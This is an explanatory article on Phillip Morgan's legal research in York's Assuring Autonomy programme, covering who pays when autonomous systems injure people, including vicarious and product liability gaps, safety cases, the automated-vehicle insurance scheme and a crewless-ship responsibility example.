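# Phillip Morgan and the law in York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme

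## What was the programme, and what was Morgan's part in it?

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme was a research programme at the University of York on the safety of robots and autonomous systems. The York researchers define an autonomous system as one that makes decisions independently of human control. Some of these systems only advise a person, while others also carry out their decisions. The programme ran from 2018 to 2023 and cost £12 million. Most of it was engineering, but some of its researchers also worked with philosophers, clinicians and a lawyer, Phillip Morgan of York Law School, on who should pay when an autonomous system injures someone. Morgan was a specialist in tort, the part of civil law under which an injured person can claim compensation from a wrongdoer without relying on a contract.

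The University of York (2017) announced in November that Lloyd's Register Foundation had pledged £10 million of the money and the university £2 million. The Foundation is a British charity that draws part of its income from the profits of Lloyd's Register Group, an engineering and technical services company. In a 2016 review, it had concluded that the difficulty of assuring and regulating robots was one of the biggest obstacles to benefiting from them. John McDermid, a York professor of software safety, led the programme from its start in January 2018. The University of York counts 26 demonstrator projects, 169 peer-reviewed papers and training for more than 1,000 people in *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. These are the university's own counts of activity, and they don't show whether any particular machine became safer.

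The Centre for Assuring Autonomy followed in January 2024, according to the University of York's *The Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, with the same two partners and McDermid again as director. Lloyd's Register Foundation, in *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, values the new partnership at £10 million and records a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028. That period includes the earlier programme, so the grant probably overlaps with the programme's £12 million. McDermid and two more of Morgan's co-authors now help run the Centre: Ibrahim Habli, its research director, and Simon Burton, who worked for the engineering company Bosch when he and Morgan first published together. The University of York's *Our team* did not list Morgan among the staff and fellows in August 2026.

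### Morgan's position, and who paid for the joint work

Morgan had not been on the programme's staff either. In the University of York's *Project team*, a set of biographies for a related project, five of the researchers hold posts in the programme, while Morgan appears simply as a Reader in Law, the rank below professor. (By 2025 Morgan was a professor.)

Morgan is also a barrister, called to the Bar in 2007, and has experience of insurance, personal injury and clinical negligence cases. Morgan's academic speciality is vicarious liability, which makes one party, typically an employer, liable without fault for a tort that another, typically an employee, commits. The University of York's *Dr Phillip Morgan* mentions that the Court of Appeal cited two of Morgan's articles on the subject in a leading 2012 case, *JGE v The Trustees of the Portsmouth Roman Catholic Diocesan Trust*. The judges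 had to decide whether a diocese could be liable for the torts of a priest who was not its employee. The York group later took up the question of how far vicarious liability extends beyond ordinary employment, this time for machines.

The programme funded only part of Morgan's work with its researchers. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), the paper that set out their shared vocabulary, acknowledges partial support from the programme. Three other funders supported later or parallel projects.

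UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, gave £700,000 to a project called Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. The University of York announced the 30-month project in November 2021, in *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities*, with Habli as its leader and Morgan as one of six investigators. The project planned to produce a "responsibility assurance case", which the university's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* describes as an argument, with evidence, that the tracing and allocation of responsibility for a system is sufficient and complete.

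Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) studied how clinicians work with an AI system's advice. It was a collaboration between the programme and Bradford's teaching hospitals, funded by the MPS Foundation (University of York, *AI in the real world*, 2022). The Foundation belongs to the Medical Protection Society, which exists to protect doctors and dentists, so the funder had an evident interest in whether clinicians are liable for an AI system's mistakes. Morgan was the project's law lead, according to the team list published with its results in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025).

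Morgan's university profile wrongly calls the remaining project, Robotics for Inspection and Maintenance, a "European Research Council Horizon 2020 project". Horizon 2020 was the EU's research funding programme for 2014 to 2020, and the European Research Council, which backs individual researchers' own proposals, was only one part of it. DFKI's *RIMA*, the project record of a German AI research centre that took part, places the grant under H2020-DT-2018-1, a Horizon 2020 call that was not one of the Council's. The project ran from January 2019 to June 2023 and aimed to build a network of 13 hubs to help companies take up inspection and maintenance robots. The York programme was a member, and Morgan contributed to a legal survey, *Review of legal frameworks, standards and best practices in verification and assurance* (2020), written with Gheraibia, Kao, Alexander and one other co-author. The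 survey was intended as a single point of reference on safety, regulation and liability for anyone operating robots in the EU.

Nearly all of this work has several authors, which makes it hard to say what Morgan personally thinks. *Mind the Gaps* has six: Burton from industry, Habli and McDermid from computer science, Tom Lawton from a Bradford hospital, Zoe Porter from philosophy, and Morgan. Morgan very likely wrote much of the paper's long section on English tort law, since none of the others came from a law school. But Burton and colleagues do not say who wrote which part, and the paper's proposals belong to all six.

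Individual contributions are better documented for a later paper. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn that doctors may absorb legal liability for errors over which they have little control. Their contribution statement credits Lawton, Porter and Habli with the conception, and Morgan with drafting, analysis, visualisation and editing, so by their own account the original idea was not Morgan's. The paper also cites a chapter on vicarious liability and AI in *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, which Morgan edited with Ernest Lim. Morgan wrote that chapter alone, so it is a better source for Morgan's own views.

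### The safety case and the law of tort

Much of the programme's practical guidance concerned the safety case, also called an assurance case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For a driverless shuttle in a town centre, the main claim might be that the shuttle is safe enough on certain mapped streets, at certain speeds and in certain weather. Engineers then break that claim into smaller ones (the sensors detect pedestrians at dusk, the vehicle stops if a sensor fails), attach test results or analysis to each, and write down what they have assumed about the streets.

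Burton and colleagues want the argument for automated driving to cover four sources of danger: the driving function itself, failures elsewhere in the vehicle, misuse, and critical situations that other road users create. Carmakers who follow the industry standard ISO 26262 already have to write safety cases, but the standard deals only with hazards from malfunction. A driverless car can hit someone even when every component works as designed. In 2019 there was no consensus on what would make a safety case for such a car convincing. The programme later published its own method, SACE. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes it as the first to define a detailed process for building a safety case for an autonomous system.

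In a safety case, engineers have to justify the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after every measure to reduce it. A system with a good safety case may therefore still injure someone, and that person will want to know who pays. In England, that usually depends on tort law. Burton and colleagues use English law as their example because the United States, Singapore, Australia and other common law countries share its basic structure.

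In tort, the injured person sues, usually for money, which lawyers call damages, whereas the state prosecutes crimes in order to punish. Criminal courts also require a higher degree of fault and seldom deal with unintentional harm that kills nobody. Most injuries from autonomous systems would not be crimes even if a person had caused them in the same way.

A regulator sets rules for a product and may approve it before sale, but approval does not protect the maker or the user from a claim if the product later hurts someone. Regulation also does not ordinarily compensate the victim, so Burton and colleagues conclude that removing tort from an area removes compensation from it.

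Three kinds of claim matter most for autonomous systems:

- **Negligence** is the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the defendant owed care. The claimant has to prove the fault. The level of conduct that a court requires, the standard of care, is usually that of a reasonable person doing the same job.
- **Vicarious liability** lets the victim sue the wrongdoer's employer as well, without proving that the employer did anything wrong. Two things must hold: the relationship must be employment or something close to it, and the tort must be closely connected with that relationship. If a delivery driver runs someone over through careless driving at work, driver and employer are both liable. But someone must have committed a tort in the first place.
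- **Product liability** falls on producers for harm that defective products cause, in the UK mainly under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The claimant need not prove fault under the Act, but does need to prove a defect, meaning that the product is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect.

### Three gaps and their common causes

Burton and colleagues organise the whole problem around three "gaps", one each from engineering, ethics and law.

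The **semantic gap** is the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to write into its specification. One of the two case studies is AI Clinician, a system that advises intensive care doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The intention is to treat and cure the patient, but the specification is much narrower. The system uses 48 recorded variables to place the patient in one of 750 states, then recommends the doses most likely to lead to a better state. Because it works only from the electronic record, it may recommend more fluid for a patient when a doctor at the bedside could tell that the patient already has too much.

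A **responsibility gap** opens when no human had enough control or knowledge to deserve moral blame for what a system did. The term comes from Andreas Matthias, who described the problem in 2004. Burton and colleagues analyse it using two conditions for blame that go back to Aristotle. The person must have had control, so that the action reflected what they intended, and must have understood the action and its likely consequences, though ignorance due to negligence is no excuse. A manufacturer who could not fully specify what the system should do, and who cannot work out afterwards why it did what it did, may meet neither condition and still have helped to cause the accident.

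A **liability gap** arises when the victim bears a loss that someone else would have had to pay for if a human had done the work. It need not coincide with a responsibility gap, because people can owe compensation without deserving blame. The standard example is an employer under vicarious liability.

According to Burton and colleagues, all three gaps have the same three root causes. One is that the environment is too complex and changeable to describe fully in advance. City streets contain road users of many sizes and speeds, new kinds of vehicle will join them, and people will change how they walk and drive once automated cars are common.

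The system itself is also unpredictable. An image classifier might give an 83% probability that a shape in one video frame is a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks identical to a human, it might give 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. Machine learning lets engineers train a function they cannot write down as rules, but Burton and colleagues point out that the semantic gap remains, because the engineers must then show that what the system has learned matches what they wanted.

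The last cause is the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. A human driver may cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle, which breaks a traffic rule but is what other drivers expect. With no human driver, someone has to decide in advance what the car should do. The transfer also happens, to a lesser degree, when a system only gives advice, since a busy doctor may stop questioning its recommendations.

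These causes explain the semantic and responsibility gaps better than they explain the liability gap. Unpredictable streets and classifiers can explain why a specification falls short and why nobody foresaw an accident. Vicarious liability is lost for the simpler reason that a machine is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so its user has no tort to answer for. This would be true even if engineers understood the machine completely. Burton and colleagues partly concede this when they attribute the liability gap in part to the replacement of human workers in general. If that is right, better engineering could greatly narrow the semantic gap and still leave some victims with no one to sue.

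## Why might the victim of an autonomous system go uncompensated?

When a firm replaces a worker with a machine, an injured person can lose their best claim. Burton and colleagues give an example in which A carelessly injures B while working as C's employee. A is liable in negligence and C is vicariously liable, but B will usually pursue C, who is more likely to have the money.

Now suppose that C buys a machine to do A's work, and the machine injures B in the same way. The machine is property and not a legal person (a human being or an organisation such as a company), so it cannot commit a tort. B therefore loses both claims, even if the same conduct by A would plainly have been negligent.

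B can still try to show that C was careless. Employers must take reasonable care to select, train and monitor their staff, and Burton and colleagues think a court could by analogy expect the user of a machine to choose a suitable one, maintain and update it, and monitor its performance. But B would have to prove that C was at fault, whereas an employer can be vicariously liable without being at fault. A firm that follows the manufacturer's guidance will rarely be at fault, particularly when it can't see how the software reaches its decisions. C is also liable only for foreseeable types of harm, and the semantic gap makes unexpected harm likely.

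### Claims against the maker

B may also have a claim against the manufacturer. Burton and colleagues discuss two such claims and think neither makes up for the lost one.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable without fault, but only for products, which the Act defines as goods or electricity. Software built into a robot probably qualifies, but software delivered over the internet probably does not, even if it is an update to the same robot. A commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), makes a similar distinction between hospital radiology equipment with built-in AI, which might be a product, and a chatbot that a clinician consults, which seems not to be.

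The victim has to prove a defect, which is harder when the danger is well known, because people are then entitled to expect less safety. Coffee is not defective merely because it is hot, and Burton and colleagues expect courts to reason the same way about autonomous systems. A defect is harder still to prove if the product met the regulator's safety standards.

Even then, the producer has two useful defences. One covers defects that arose after supply, which matters if a system learned its dangerous behaviour in use. The other, the "state of the art" defence, applies when a producer of such products could not have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts read this defence narrowly, but some faults in machine learning may be impossible to discover before they injure someone.

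The defence about later defects probably matters less than the paper suggests. Many manufacturers train a system before release and then ship a fixed version, so a dangerous tendency is already there at supply, even if it does no harm until conditions on the street change. Burton and colleagues also accept that the learning design could be the defect. The doubt about software is the bigger obstacle for systems shipped this way, because their makers change them mainly through downloaded updates.

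A claim in negligence avoids the argument over what counts as a product, but the victim has to prove fault, for instance that the manufacturer's testing was inadequate given the risks it should have foreseen at the time. A manufacturer may take a known risk if there is real demand for the product, it is as safe as reasonable cost allows, and the danger is not far out of proportion to the social benefit. Burton and colleagues think the benefits of autonomous systems are large enough that courts will probably tolerate the semantic gap.

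Morgan (2025) adds a practical difficulty in the chapter *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*. Different companies may have supplied the vehicle, the control software, the training data and the updates, so a victim may not know whom to sue and will need expensive experts to find out. Most motor claims are small. Insurers settle them by rough rules about fault, and courts seldom need expert evidence to decide whether somebody drove badly. But someone with a claim worth a few thousand pounds cannot pay for a forensic study of a driving system.

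### How large is the gap?

The reason differs between the two case studies in *Mind the Gaps*. A fully automated car has no driver, so the ordinary claim against a driver is unavailable. Parliament dealt with this in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the vehicle's insurer pay. Burton and colleagues call that an ad hoc solution because it doesn't help victims of other autonomous machines, including other kinds of delivery system.

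With the sepsis system, a doctor still makes the final decision. If the doctor treats the patient negligently, the patient can sue the doctor or the hospital as before. The patient may go uncompensated only where the doctor reasonably relied on bad advice. Suppose the system recommends a dose that no competent specialist would have suggested, and the doctor has no reason to doubt it. If a human specialist had given that advice, the specialist would have been negligent and the hospital vicariously liable. When the system gives it, possibly nobody is liable. Clyde & Co reach the same conclusion seven years later, saying the defendant will argue that relying on the tool was reasonable, so there was no breach of duty and the claim fails.

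### Tech neutrality and the proposed remedy

Burton and colleagues argue that leaving victims without a claim is unfair to them and distorts what firms choose to buy. They propose that tort law should be "tech neutral", with liability differing only when safety does. The law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that poses the same risk to others as the method it replaces.

Their remedy is a new statute that would treat an autonomous system as if it were a person only for the purpose of making its user liable, much as an employer is liable for an employee. They reject full legal personhood because it would let a system own property and bring lawsuits. They also point out that autonomous systems can already form contracts on behalf of their users, so the law already treats machines as a kind of agent in some cases.

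Suppose a delivery firm can use either a human courier, who would cause £1,000 of wrongful harm a year, or a pavement robot, which would cause £1,500. Harm is "wrongful" here if it results from conduct that would be negligent in a person. The courier is an employee, the firm chose and maintained the robot carefully, and nobody can prove a case against the robot's maker.

| | Wrongful harm a year | Firm pays under present law | Firm pays under the proposal |
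|---|---|---|---|
| Human courier | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Robot | £1,500 | £0 | £1,500 |

Under present law, the firm saves £1,000 by switching to the robot, the more dangerous option, and the robot's victims bear the whole £1,500. If the robot is also £300 a year cheaper to run, the firm gains £1,300. Under the proposal, the firm would lose £200, which is also the net loss to everyone taken together, because the switch causes £500 more harm and saves £300. Suppose also that an extra sensor costs £200 a year and cuts the robot's harm from £1,500 to £900. Liability gives the firm no reason to buy it today, but under the proposal buying it would leave the firm £400 better off.

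Morgan developed the idea alone, under the name "tech-impartiality", in the chapter on vicarious liability in the *Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*. The principle there also requires that replacing an existing way of working with a new technology should not erode victims' rights. Morgan confines the statutory vicarious liability to commercial settings, which keeps it close to employment but leaves a gap at home. A householder who carelessly injures a neighbour while mowing the lawn has to pay compensation, but may not have to if a robot mower does the same thing.

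### Judging a machine's conduct

Vicarious liability requires a tort, and the tort of negligence requires a standard of care. *Mind the Gaps* implies but does not state that a machine should meet the standard of a reasonable human, since it repeatedly asks whether the machine's action would have been a tort if a person had done it.

Judging autonomous systems by human standards is practical because a judge can decide whether a robot crossed a pavement carelessly, as judges already do for cyclists, without asking how its software works. Small claims would stay cheap. This approach also deals sensibly with errors that no person would make. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign has driven badly by human standards, even if every car on the market would have made the same mistake. A "reasonable system" standard might excuse the error, at least while the technology is poor.

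The human standard is too lenient, though, where machines can do much better than people. Suppose a child runs out too late for any human driver to stop, but a car with ordinary automated braking would have stopped in time. An autonomous car that hit the child would still meet the human standard. For some tasks, there may also be no human performance to compare with.

Ryan Abbott, a law professor, takes up this problem in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020). Abbott's principle of AI legal neutrality, that the law should not discriminate between an AI system and a person who does the same task, is close to York's. But Abbott starts from the opposite worry, that strict product liability can treat a machine's supplier more harshly than negligence treats a person, and so deter suppliers from providing machines that would save lives. If a supplier shows that a machine is safer than a reasonable person,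 Abbott would make the supplier liable only in negligence, and the court would judge what the machine did rather than how engineers designed it. Once such machines are common, Abbott would hold people to the machine's standard, so a driver who is careful by today's standard might be negligent.

The two proposals concern different defendants, and a legislature could adopt both. York's uses present human conduct as the baseline, while Abbott's lets the baseline rise as the technology improves. A rising baseline gives better incentives but would make many ordinary people negligent for performing only as well as a human can. Abbott later contributed to *Tort Liability and Autonomous Systems Accidents* (2023), a collection that Morgan edited and introduced with a chapter on the challenges to tort law and its future development.

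### Why should the user pay?

Burton and colleagues argue that a delivery firm should be liable for harm caused by its robot because the firm, as the user, chooses between the person and the machine. This holds even though the producer can redesign the robot and the firm mostly cannot. If Parliament only strengthened claims against manufacturers, the user would still shed liability by switching from people to machines. A user who has to pay will prefer safer machines and can demand an indemnity (a contractual promise to cover such losses) from the seller.

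This works well for a large hospital group or a supermarket. But a small firm buying from a very large technology company may have no bargaining power, and may be unable to tell a safe robot from a dangerous one before accidents happen. It may also be uninsured, since English law makes insurance compulsory in only a few areas.

A more awkward objection is that the example above assumed the courier was an employee. If the courier is genuinely in business on their own account, the firm is not vicariously liable for the courier's negligence, and the victim must sue the courier. Under the proposal, replacing that courier with a robot would raise the firm's liability from nothing to £1,500. A tech-neutral rule therefore depends on which human arrangement the robot replaces, and many firms use both employees and contractors. The best reply is probably that a robot is more like an employee, because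 the firm controls the robot's work and the robot has no assets or insurance of its own. That is a good reason to make the firm pay, but it is based more on protecting victims than on neutrality.

### The insurance scheme for vehicles

Parliament has intervened for automated vehicles. Under section 2 of the 2018 Act, when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured person without proof of fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who was liable, such as the manufacturer. If the vehicle has no insurance, the owner must pay the injured person instead.

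Morgan calls the Act a "sticking plaster" and says it does too little in some places and too much in others. It applies only when nobody needs to monitor the vehicle. A less advanced system may ask a person to take over without leaving them enough time to understand the situation and react. If that person did all they reasonably could, the victim is left with the difficult claim against the manufacturer. When Morgan wrote, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, the industry fund that pays when an ordinary driver has no insurance, also had no agreement to cover victims of uninsured automated vehicles.

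However, the Act breaches tech-impartiality, because a person hit by an ordinary car must prove that the driver was at fault, while a person hit by an automated car need not. In the courier example, suppose that the robot and the human are equally safe, and that each causes £1,000 of wrongful harm and £400 of accidental harm that no amount of care would have prevented. A rule like section 2 would make the firm pay £1,400 for the robot but £1,000 for the human. Morgan notes that Parliament never considered judging the vehicle by the standard of a human driver or a "reasonable robot", though Morgan leans towards strict liability for both kinds of car.

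That difference may be smaller in practice than on paper. Since insurance became compulsory, courts have held drivers to such a high standard that even a learner must drive like an experienced and skilful motorist. As Morgan's chapter describes, this already brings negligence on the roads close to strict liability.

The scheme still needs a standard of conduct when the victim was partly to blame. Section 3 requires the court to reduce the compensation as it would in an ordinary claim, so the judge apparently has to imagine that the car had a human driver or was a defective product. Morgan warns that this could bring in human standards "via the back door".

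Morgan sees most value in the insurers' right to recover their money. An insurer can afford experts, compare many accidents involving the same model, and choose a good test case. But it has only the victim's weak claims against manufacturers, so Morgan expects the loss usually to stay with the insurer. Statutory vicarious liability would very likely leave the loss with users in the same way. It would compensate victims and correct the firm's choice between a courier and a robot, but unless Parliament also reformed product liability, manufacturers would bear the cost mainly through lost sales and indemnities they had agreed to.

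The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not settle these problems. It was still a bill when Morgan wrote. The bill replaced the minister's list of automated vehicles with a formal authorisation process and otherwise left the insurer's liability unchanged. In deciding what to authorise, the minister must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Parliament therefore adopted a human benchmark for allowing vehicles onto the road, but not for deciding who pays after a crash.

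### The 2026 legal statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for technology, published a 130-page Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. Its conclusion appears to rebut the York argument. The drafters found "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not apply to AI failures, the Law Gazette reported, though they knew of no case in which a court had applied it to one. The statement does not bind judges, but Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements. Whittaker belonged to the expert group the drafters consulted. So did Abbott, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*.

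The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had deliberately given no opinion on what the law should be, so the statement is not an argument against a new statute. It also shares York's central premise. As Whittaker summarises it, AI is not a legal person, and nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does. An employer is liable only if a human employee acted wrongfully while using the system. The drafters also think pure software is unlikely to count as goods under the 1987 Act, which the Law Commission plans to review.

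The statement does weaken Morgan's case on causation, the need to prove that the defendant's carelessness led to the injury. Morgan warns that the complexity of automated vehicles may make this extremely difficult. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes several ways the drafters think a court could help. If a developer should have kept records and did not, the judge can view the victim's evidence generously and the developer's critically. If scientists cannot show what would have happened otherwise, it may be enough that the defendant materially increased the risk, as the courts held for workers with asbestos disease. And a system's autonomy need not break the chain of causation between a developer's carelessness and the injury, just as the actions of a child usually do not.

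All of these help only against a careless defendant, so they do nothing for B when C used the machine reasonably and its maker took reasonable care. Mandagere reports the drafters' view that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict. Lavy acknowledged that people had raised this gap during the consultation, and stressed that in the real world somebody has always decided to deploy the AI. That is true, but in negligence that person is liable only if they were careless in making the decision or carrying it out. Lavy did call a gap "more theoretical than real", but that remark concerned proof of causation.

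The statement's most promising substitute for vicarious liability is the non-delegable duty, which a defendant cannot discharge by giving the work to somebody else. Hospitals owe one to their patients. In the statement's example, an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. This covers many of the hospital cases in which York saw a gap. But such a duty normally requires only that somebody take reasonable care, so a patient may still lose if the trust and the developer were both careful. Outside hospitals these duties are exceptional. Mandagere lists those that employers owe to their own staff and those that arise from operations creating dangers on the highway. A person injured by a pavement robot could try to claim under the second. If that failed, and nobody had been careless, the victims in the courier example would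 still bear the £1,500 themselves.

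## How did the team connect safety engineering to legal responsibility?

Someone who sues a manufacturer in negligence over a dangerous design must prove that the manufacturer should have foreseen the danger when the product left its control. Burton and colleagues argue that the semantic gap makes this difficult. If designers cannot fully specify safe behaviour, a claimant will struggle to show what those designers should have anticipated.

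In the earlier example, an image classifier labels the same shape a pedestrian in one frame and a road sign in the next. If a car relying on it hit someone because of the second frame, the manufacturer's lawyers would point out that no engineer could have predicted that this frame would fool the classifier, and they would be right. But English courts ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, and the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. Developers know that classifiers sometimes change their output for no visible reason, and an injured pedestrian is an obvious result. Foreseeability is therefore probably easier to prove here than the paper suggests. The claimant's bigger problem is showing what the manufacturer should have done about the risk.

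Burton and colleagues explain that a carmaker can add other kinds of sensor and check one against another, confine the car to streets mapped in detail, or make it stop at the roadside when a situation is ambiguous. Each of these precautions costs money or makes the car less useful. A court would have to decide how many of them a reasonable manufacturer would have taken, and would normally look to industry standards for help.

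### Standards and codes as evidence of care

Meeting the minimum standards of a government or other relevant body is generally evidence that a product's manufacturer was not negligent. It is not conclusive, because a court can find that a whole industry has been careless. In 2019, according to Burton and colleagues, there were no such standards for autonomous systems, so it was unclear what anyone could reasonably expect of a manufacturer. This left both claimants and careful manufacturers without a benchmark to support their case, so they had to rely on expert witnesses, whom manufacturers can usually afford more easily.

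In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) report limited consensus on good practice for safe machine learning, despite many published standards. They also point out that a company may face sanctions for ignoring an established standard even if no law requires it to comply. Morgan is not an author of this York paper, but its acknowledgements thank Morgan for advice.

Lawyers disagree about how much weight standards should carry. Drawing on several decades of case law, Marchant (2025, *Journal of Tort Law*) argues that compliance with private safety standards for automated vehicles should help the manufacturer's defence and that failure to comply should help the injured person's claim, though neither should be decisive. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) offers developers a stronger defence based on *Bolam*, an English medical case. Under *Bolam*, a professional is not negligent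 if a responsible body of professional opinion accepts what they did. Applying this test to AI would give developers a good deal of control over the standard by which courts judge them. It would also be difficult while developers have so little accepted practice to follow.

Burton and colleagues propose that industries write codes of practice, which they call "soft law". A code can change faster than legislation and apply in several countries, and it may influence what courts expect of a reasonable company. It could also commit its members to compensating people injured by their systems. If a company broke the code, its auditors might have to record a formal reservation in its annual report.

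The promise of compensation would help victims more than the rules on safe practice. Those rules help a claimant when a company breaks them, but a company that follows them can cite its compliance to help defeat a claim. Under the promise, companies would compensate even victims who cannot prove fault. But a voluntary code binds only the companies that join, and those least willing to pay have the least reason to join.

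For automated vehicles, the UK government is writing the safety standard itself. Its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* began consultation on the principles that these vehicles must meet under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Clyde & Co's *Automated Vehicles* (2025) predicts that the Act's human benchmark will shape liability and how claims are handled. Any such influence would be indirect. For instance, the benchmark might be used as evidence of what a reasonable developer should achieve. Developers must also keep meeting the safety requirements throughout a vehicle's life, which may help a claimant complaining about a later update.

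### Three points of contact between the disciplines

Burton and colleagues identify three stages at which engineers, ethicists and lawyers could already work together. They want this collaboration to be continuous, so that each stage informs the others.

In the first stage, the team defines the environment in which the system will operate. For a driverless shuttle, the engineers would describe the streets and the limits of the sensors. The rest of the team would add the traffic laws, earlier court decisions, how much risk people will tolerate, and local attitudes to safety.

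The second is detailed design and evaluation. Engineers use simulation to find situations at the edge of what they expect the system to handle, such as a car that could avoid an obstacle only by exceeding the speed limit. A mixed group then decides what the car should do, using reflective equilibrium, a method Burton and colleagues take mainly from the philosopher John Rawls. The members compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and their beliefs about what is technically possible, and revise any of these until they fit together. If they can't find an acceptable response, the engineers must redesign the system or restrict where it operates.

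After an accident, a similar group would draw on the perspectives that informed the design to analyse what happened and help allocate blame and liability.

Foreseeability would be much easier to prove once a design team has simulated a situation and argued about it, because the manufacturer can then hardly claim that nobody could have anticipated it. A cautious company lawyer might therefore prefer the team to keep few records. But that is risky too, because a company that never looked for difficult situations may have to explain why its testing was inadequate.

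Burton and colleagues think people could start on all three with existing knowledge. They call other proposals "largely aspirational", although researchers were already working on them. These include the soft-law codes and a call for more agile regulation that explicitly weighs benefits against risks and lets people contest a system's decisions.

Another aspirational proposal is a broader safety case that would explain how the developers had identified the semantic, responsibility and liability gaps and what they had done about them. It would also show how moral and legal responsibility was divided between the manufacturer, the operator and the user. For a delivery robot, it might make the manufacturer responsible for detecting pedestrians and the operator for cleaning the sensors every morning. Data from the robot's use would then show whether the original assumptions were correct. Burton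 and colleagues mention some early validation of this kind of monitoring in the treatment of an irregular heartbeat after chest surgery.

Such a division of responsibility would not bind the victim. A pedestrian has not agreed to anything in the safety case, and English law does not let a business use a contract or notice to exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury. The division could still help a court decide what each company had undertaken to do, and help the companies settle who should reimburse whom. The companies need to be clear about what they mean by "responsible" for it to serve these purposes.

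### Four senses of responsibility

Porter, Ryan and colleagues tried to provide that clarity in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023). Morgan is the third of eight authors on the revised version. Another author, Joanna Al-Qaddoumi, was also from York Law School, so the legal analysis is not necessarily Morgan's.

The team analyses the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be an AI system, a person or an institution. The occurrence can be a decision, action, omission or consequence, and an asterisk marks a machine's decisions, actions and omissions. The team then distinguishes four senses of "responsible", adapting a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

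| Sense | Meaning | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A was a cause of O | A was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for O |
| Role | A's role includes a task, moral duty or legal duty concerning O | Four criteria for whether the role is appropriate |
| Legal liability | A is liable to punishment or to pay compensation for O | In negligence: A owed a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm was within the scope of the duty |
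| Moral | O is attributable to A, who may also deserve blame | A caused O, could in practice have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the consequences. For blame, A must also have fallen short of a moral duty or standard |

Criminal liability generally requires prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. An AI system can cause events and have tasks, but it cannot have duties, be liable or deserve blame. Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot be morally responsible because it cannot choose to act differently.

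The causal test is easiest to understand when either of two causes would be enough alone. Suppose two factories each release enough poison to kill every fish in a river. Neither release is necessary, since the other would kill the fish anyway. But each factory's poison, the river's flow and the presence of the fish together form a set of conditions that is enough to kill them and would not be enough without that poison. So the test counts both factories as causes.

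English courts usually apply a narrower test, whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's breach, and relax it only in exceptional cases. A company can therefore count as a cause under the York test and still win in court. The York test also does not rank causes, so a design decision made years earlier counts as much as a failure seconds before the crash. That is useful to an accident investigator, who wants to find everything that could be fixed, but a judge dividing compensation between several defendants must also decide how much each contributed.

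The criteria for a role are that it should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. A driver who must instantly take control of an automated car has an unachievable role. An engineer has conflicting duties if a product is due before it will be safe.

### The crewless ship

Porter and colleagues try out the framework on a fictitious accident. An operator on shore is controlling a crewless cargo ship and sees that it will hit a crewed vessel. The connection fails before the operator can change course, so the ship switches to autonomous mode.

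It is raining heavily, and salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The engineers trained the collision-avoidance system to cope when one of its sensors performs badly, but these images are worse than it can handle. The system fails to classify the other vessel in time and does not change course. The other vessel's crew expect the ship to follow the international collision rules and realise too late that it won't, and several of them die.

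All the actors below played some causal part. Porter and colleagues assume, for the sake of the example, that every actor except the AI system also had a relevant legal duty.

| Actor | Possible part in the collision | What a negligence claim would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance system | Failed to classify the vessel and avoid it | No claim possible |
| Remote operator | Sent no signal to change course | Whether the operator could reasonably have done anything else |
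| Communications provider | Lost the connection | Whether it had maintained an adequate service |
| Ship's owner | Allowed salt to build up on the cameras | Whether it had arranged proper inspection and maintenance |
| Camera maker | Supplied cameras that salt could disable | Whether it had considered conditions at sea |
| AI developer | Supplied a system that could not cope | Whether it had allowed for foreseeable conditions |
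| Ship's manufacturer | Decided that the system was safe to install | Whether it had installed and tested everything properly and explained the maintenance |

The operator is not morally responsible for failing to send the signal, because the connection had been lost. But the operator might deserve some blame for not raising an alarm, if that was possible. The owner could have had the cameras cleaned and could have foreseen the danger of leaving them dirty. Whether the manufacturer deserves blame depends largely on whether it should have realised that its system's inevitable mistakes could kill someone.

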